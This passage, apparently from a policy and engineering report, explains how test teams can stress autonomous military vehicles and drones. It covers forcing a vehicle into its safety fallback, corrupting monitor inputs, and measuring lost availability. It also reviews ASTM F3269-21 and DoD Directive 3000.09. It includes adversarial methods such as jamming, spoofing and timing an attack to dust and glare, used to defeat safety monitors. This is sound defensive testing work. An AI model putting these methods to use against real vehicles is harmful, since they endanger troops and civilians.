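Some inputs come from outside the vehicle. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Whether or not that definition is adopted, a weapon's monitor may depend on such software, so testers should include its output in their list of inputs.

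Certifying a component doesn't establish who can influence its data. The collision-avoidance equipment in the TCAS experiments was certified, but it still accepted a false aircraft as real.

### Searching, corrupting and interrupting

Next, the team searches for the easiest way for an opponent to force the system into its fallback. The team begins with real objects and movements, as in the braking example, because these require no access to the vehicle.

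It is hard to know when to stop searching, but two teams can search separately and compare their results to estimate how many forcing conditions remain unfound. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in much the same way. Suppose the first team finds eight conditions and the second finds six, four of which the first team also found. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The teams have found ten different conditions between them, so about two remain. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to miss the conditions that are hard to find.

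The team then corrupts the monitor's inputs, first one at a time and then together. An input can be missing, outdated, falsely alarming or falsely reassuring. For the six inputs in the table, that makes 24 single tests, 240 tests of pairs and 1,280 tests of three at once. A simulator can run them all, but the team can repeat only a few on a real vehicle. For those, it makes sense to choose inputs that one opponent could corrupt together, such as the satellite position and the control link. If the designer has calculated how many corrupted channels the monitor can withstand, the tests should corrupt at least one more, to show whether the vehicle stays safe when the monitor can no longer determine the true situation.

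The safest way to run this test is to write the false values directly into the monitor's input. This needs no transmitter, so it can't set off alarms in passing aircraft, as the counter-drone equipment near Washington apparently did. But it doesn't show whether an opponent could produce those values in practice, so a failure may exaggerate the danger.

Finally, the team repeatedly switches the most effective disturbances on and off, with some gaps shorter than the hold time and some longer. It looks for long stoppages after brief interference and for control returning too early.

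### Recording what happened and testing again

A count of fallbacks leaves out too much, so the vehicle should record every change of mode with its time and reason. This is an invented ten-minute log:

| Start | Mode | Reason for the change | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0:00 | Primary controller | Start of test | 3:10 |
| 3:10 | Fallback | Obstacle ahead | 0:50 |
| 4:00 | Primary controller | Path clear | 0:20 |
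| 4:20 | Fallback | Same obstacle | 1:40 |
| 6:00 | Primary controller | Path clear | 4:00 |

The vehicle spent 25% of the time in its fallback and switched 0.4 times a minute on average. The log also shows that three of the four switches came within 70 seconds and that the primary controller drove straight back to the same obstacle. A better route would have prevented the second stop.

The vehicle can't record whether someone caused a stop on purpose. The test team knows which stops it caused, so it should keep its own log, with a clock synchronised with the vehicle's. In service nobody has that second log, so operators can only look for patterns, such as repeated stops at one place.

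The team keeps every forcing condition it finds and reruns them all after each change. An update to the primary controller leaves the safety proof intact, but the new version may drive closer to obstacles and reach the trigger boundary more often, so the old availability results no longer apply. Testing also has to start again when opponents adopt a new method or the vehicle moves to a different area, even if the software hasn't changed.

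### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced fallbacks per hour | Fallbacks the test team caused, divided by the hours it spent interfering | Including quiet hours makes the figure look better |
| Time in fallback | Share of the test during which the fallback is in charge | One stop of 30 minutes counts the same as 30 stops of one minute |
| Switches per minute | Changes of control in either direction | The average hides bursts, so the worst minute matters too |
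| Opponent effort per minute of lost availability | Time spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the minutes lost | A better opponent may need less effort |
| Missed dangers | Share of real dangers to which the monitor responds too late or not at all | The result depends on which dangers the team presents |
| Exposure while in fallback | Minutes per hour in fallback and within the opponent's reach | A test on safe ground gives no useful figure |

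A safety filter may have no clear moment of handover, in which case the team can count partial losses. A minute at half the intended speed then counts as half a minute of lost availability.

### Choosing between two supply vehicles

In this invented assessment, an army must choose between two designs with the same primary controller and the same three obstacle sensors. The cautious design stops if any one sensor detects an obstacle, and waits a minute after the path clears. The tolerant design stops only if two sensors detect an obstacle, and waits five seconds after the path clears.

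Each design drives for 20 hours while a test team spends 36 minutes of work per hour trying to stop it. Each also faces 3,000 randomly chosen real dangers in a simulator.

| Measure | Cautious design | Tolerant design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced fallbacks per hour | 12 | 3 |
| Time in fallback | 18 minutes per hour (30%) | 2 minutes per hour (3%) |
| Switches per minute, on average | 0.4 | 0.1 |
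| Switches in the worst minute | 2 | 8 |
| Opponent effort per minute lost | 2 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Missed dangers | 0 of 3,000 | 15 of 3,000 |
| Exposure while in fallback | 12 minutes per hour | 1 minute per hour |

The cautious design is safer, but an opponent can stop it with a ninth of the effort needed to stop the other design. Evaluators can't use an overall score to rank the two designs unless they know where the vehicle will drive.

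The army first sets its safety limit at no more than one missed danger per 1,000 hours of driving. Where someone is likely to interfere, it also wants the primary controller in charge at least 90% of the time. The army has two jobs for the vehicle.

At a busy, guarded depot, someone steps into the vehicle's path about once every two hours. The tolerant design misses 0.5% of dangers, or one every 400 hours, which is too many. The cautious design passes. It missed none of 3,000 dangers, so its miss rate is probably below 0.1%, or less than one miss every 2,000 hours. It is easy to stop, but guards would soon remove anyone who kept stopping it.

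On a supply road closed to civilians, a real danger arises about once every 50 hours. The tolerant design would miss one about once every 10,000 hours, or once every 6,500 hours after allowing for sampling error, so both designs meet the safety limit. The cautious design fails on availability because it drives itself only 70% of the time and spends 12 minutes of every hour stopped within the enemy's reach. The army should choose the tolerant design for this road.

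The tolerant design could also lose 6 minutes an hour, three times what it lost in the test, before falling below 90%. If lost time grows in proportion to effort, causing that loss would take the enemy 108 minutes of work per hour, or nearly two people working full time.

The army needs to examine the tolerant design's 15 missed dangers before accepting it for the road. Suppose 13 of them happened when low sun dazzled the camera and dust hid the obstacle from the lidar. An enemy could wait for a dusty evening and then block the road, and the estimate of one miss in 10,000 hours would no longer be sensible. The test team therefore has to search for missed dangers as deliberately as it searches for forced stops. If it finds an easy way to cause them, the tolerant design fails on the road too, and the army has to send one of the designs back for changes.

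### What the civil aviation standard requires

The standards organisation ASTM International has a standard for runtime assurance on drones, F3269-21, whose title begins *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It is meant to help civil aviation authorities accept aircraft whose software they could not certify by traditional methods.

The standard requires ("shall") designers to measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts during a transfer of control, and check all incoming data for consistency. It only recommends ("should") that they set an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent frequent switching, so most of what would protect availability is optional.

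A false alarm rate would also miss much of the problem. A truthful attack causes no false alarms, and a rate measured in ordinary flight doesn't predict how many false alarms a channel attack will cause.

Designers must also calculate the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which its protection works:

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

Each R is the set of conditions in which one fallback provably works, and each M is the set in which one monitoring function provably detects trouble. The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only what both sides share. So at least one fallback and at least one monitoring function must work.

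The designer must ensure that the system operates only within this coverage. If every monitoring function needs a satellite position, jamming takes the drone outside that coverage, where the standard's guarantees no longer apply. To comply, the operator can avoid jamming, which may be impossible in a contested environment, or the designer can add a monitoring function that works without satellites.

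In one of the four flight outcomes the ASTM standard describes, the fallback takes over, can't return the aircraft to normal operation, and stays in control indefinitely. Under the standard, the system fails only if it leaves its safety limits, so this outcome counts as safe operation even though an opponent who wanted to end the mission would have succeeded.

None of the standard's numbered requirements mentions a deliberate opponent, so a designer could follow the standard exactly and still not know how easily someone could force the fallback. The standard does have good places to add that information. For example, the specification that contains the false alarm rate could also contain a limit on forced fallbacks. The standard is also meant to let designers upgrade the primary controller with few changes to the aircraft's approval, which makes it more important to repeat the availability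 tests voluntarily after an upgrade.

### What the US directive requires for weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires testing to give enough confidence that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers therefore cannot rely on a fixed list of random trials, because an adaptive opponent looks for cases the list left out.

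The directive also prescribes a fallback for when a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. The weapon must end the engagement or get new input from an operator before continuing. An opponent could try to force this by hiding until the time runs out, or by jamming the link so that no input arrives.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* is about definitions, but one of its examples applies here. A commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If they may not, tank crews can force the fallback just by scattering, which they would do anyway. A test team could measure how often this tactic works.

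The directive is clearer than the ASTM standard about availability. Its definition of failure includes loss of function caused by jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy action. Under the directive, reducing the risk of failure means keeping unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, and "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Testers should therefore report a failure if an enemy can keep a weapon permanently in its fallback, even if the weapon never hits the wrong target.

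The Department of Defense also requires new tests after changes. After a weapon passes its initial operational tests, the department's testing director can order extra tests for each new or revised operating state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again. A new fallback would add a state, and a new return rule could change the transitions, so either should prompt a decision about whether to test again. Some weapons also need approval from senior officials before development, before entering service, and again if the countermeasures that designers expect from an enemy change substantially.

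The directive has several gaps for this purpose:

- It sets no numerical limit for forced fallbacks, time in fallback or any of the other measures.
- Its tests after a software change are meant to show that "critical safety features have not been degraded", and a change can leave those intact while making the fallback easier to trigger. (It separately requires monitoring for changes that could weaken resistance to interference.)
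- It doesn't cover unarmed vehicles. The supply vehicle above would fall outside it, as would a surveillance drone.
- Weapons that attack only targets selected by an operator don't need the senior review, although the testing rules still apply to them. According to Just Security, some weapons can operate fully autonomously but are restricted to this role only by policy.

International talks have so far given testers little help, because a common testing rule would first need an agreed definition of autonomous weapons. A United Nations expert group has discussed these weapons since 2016, but Just Security reports that countries still disagree about how to define them.

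### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* also reports the order and dates the last update to January 2023.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is still the one to use, but anyone preparing a test should check for a newer one. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that a 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and give reasons.

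In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the 90-day deadline left enough time to analyse how the changes might increase the risks to US troops. He pointed out that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead another country to restrict American access to its bases or airspace. This possibility would give an adversary a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the military had rushed into service.

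An opponent may want the fallback to stay off while the weapon attacks the wrong target. A test team that looked only for forced fallbacks would miss this, and if the designer then made the monitor more tolerant in response to the team's findings, such an accident could become easier to cause. After any change that reduces forced fallbacks, testers should therefore search again for dangers the monitor misses before the weapon enters service.
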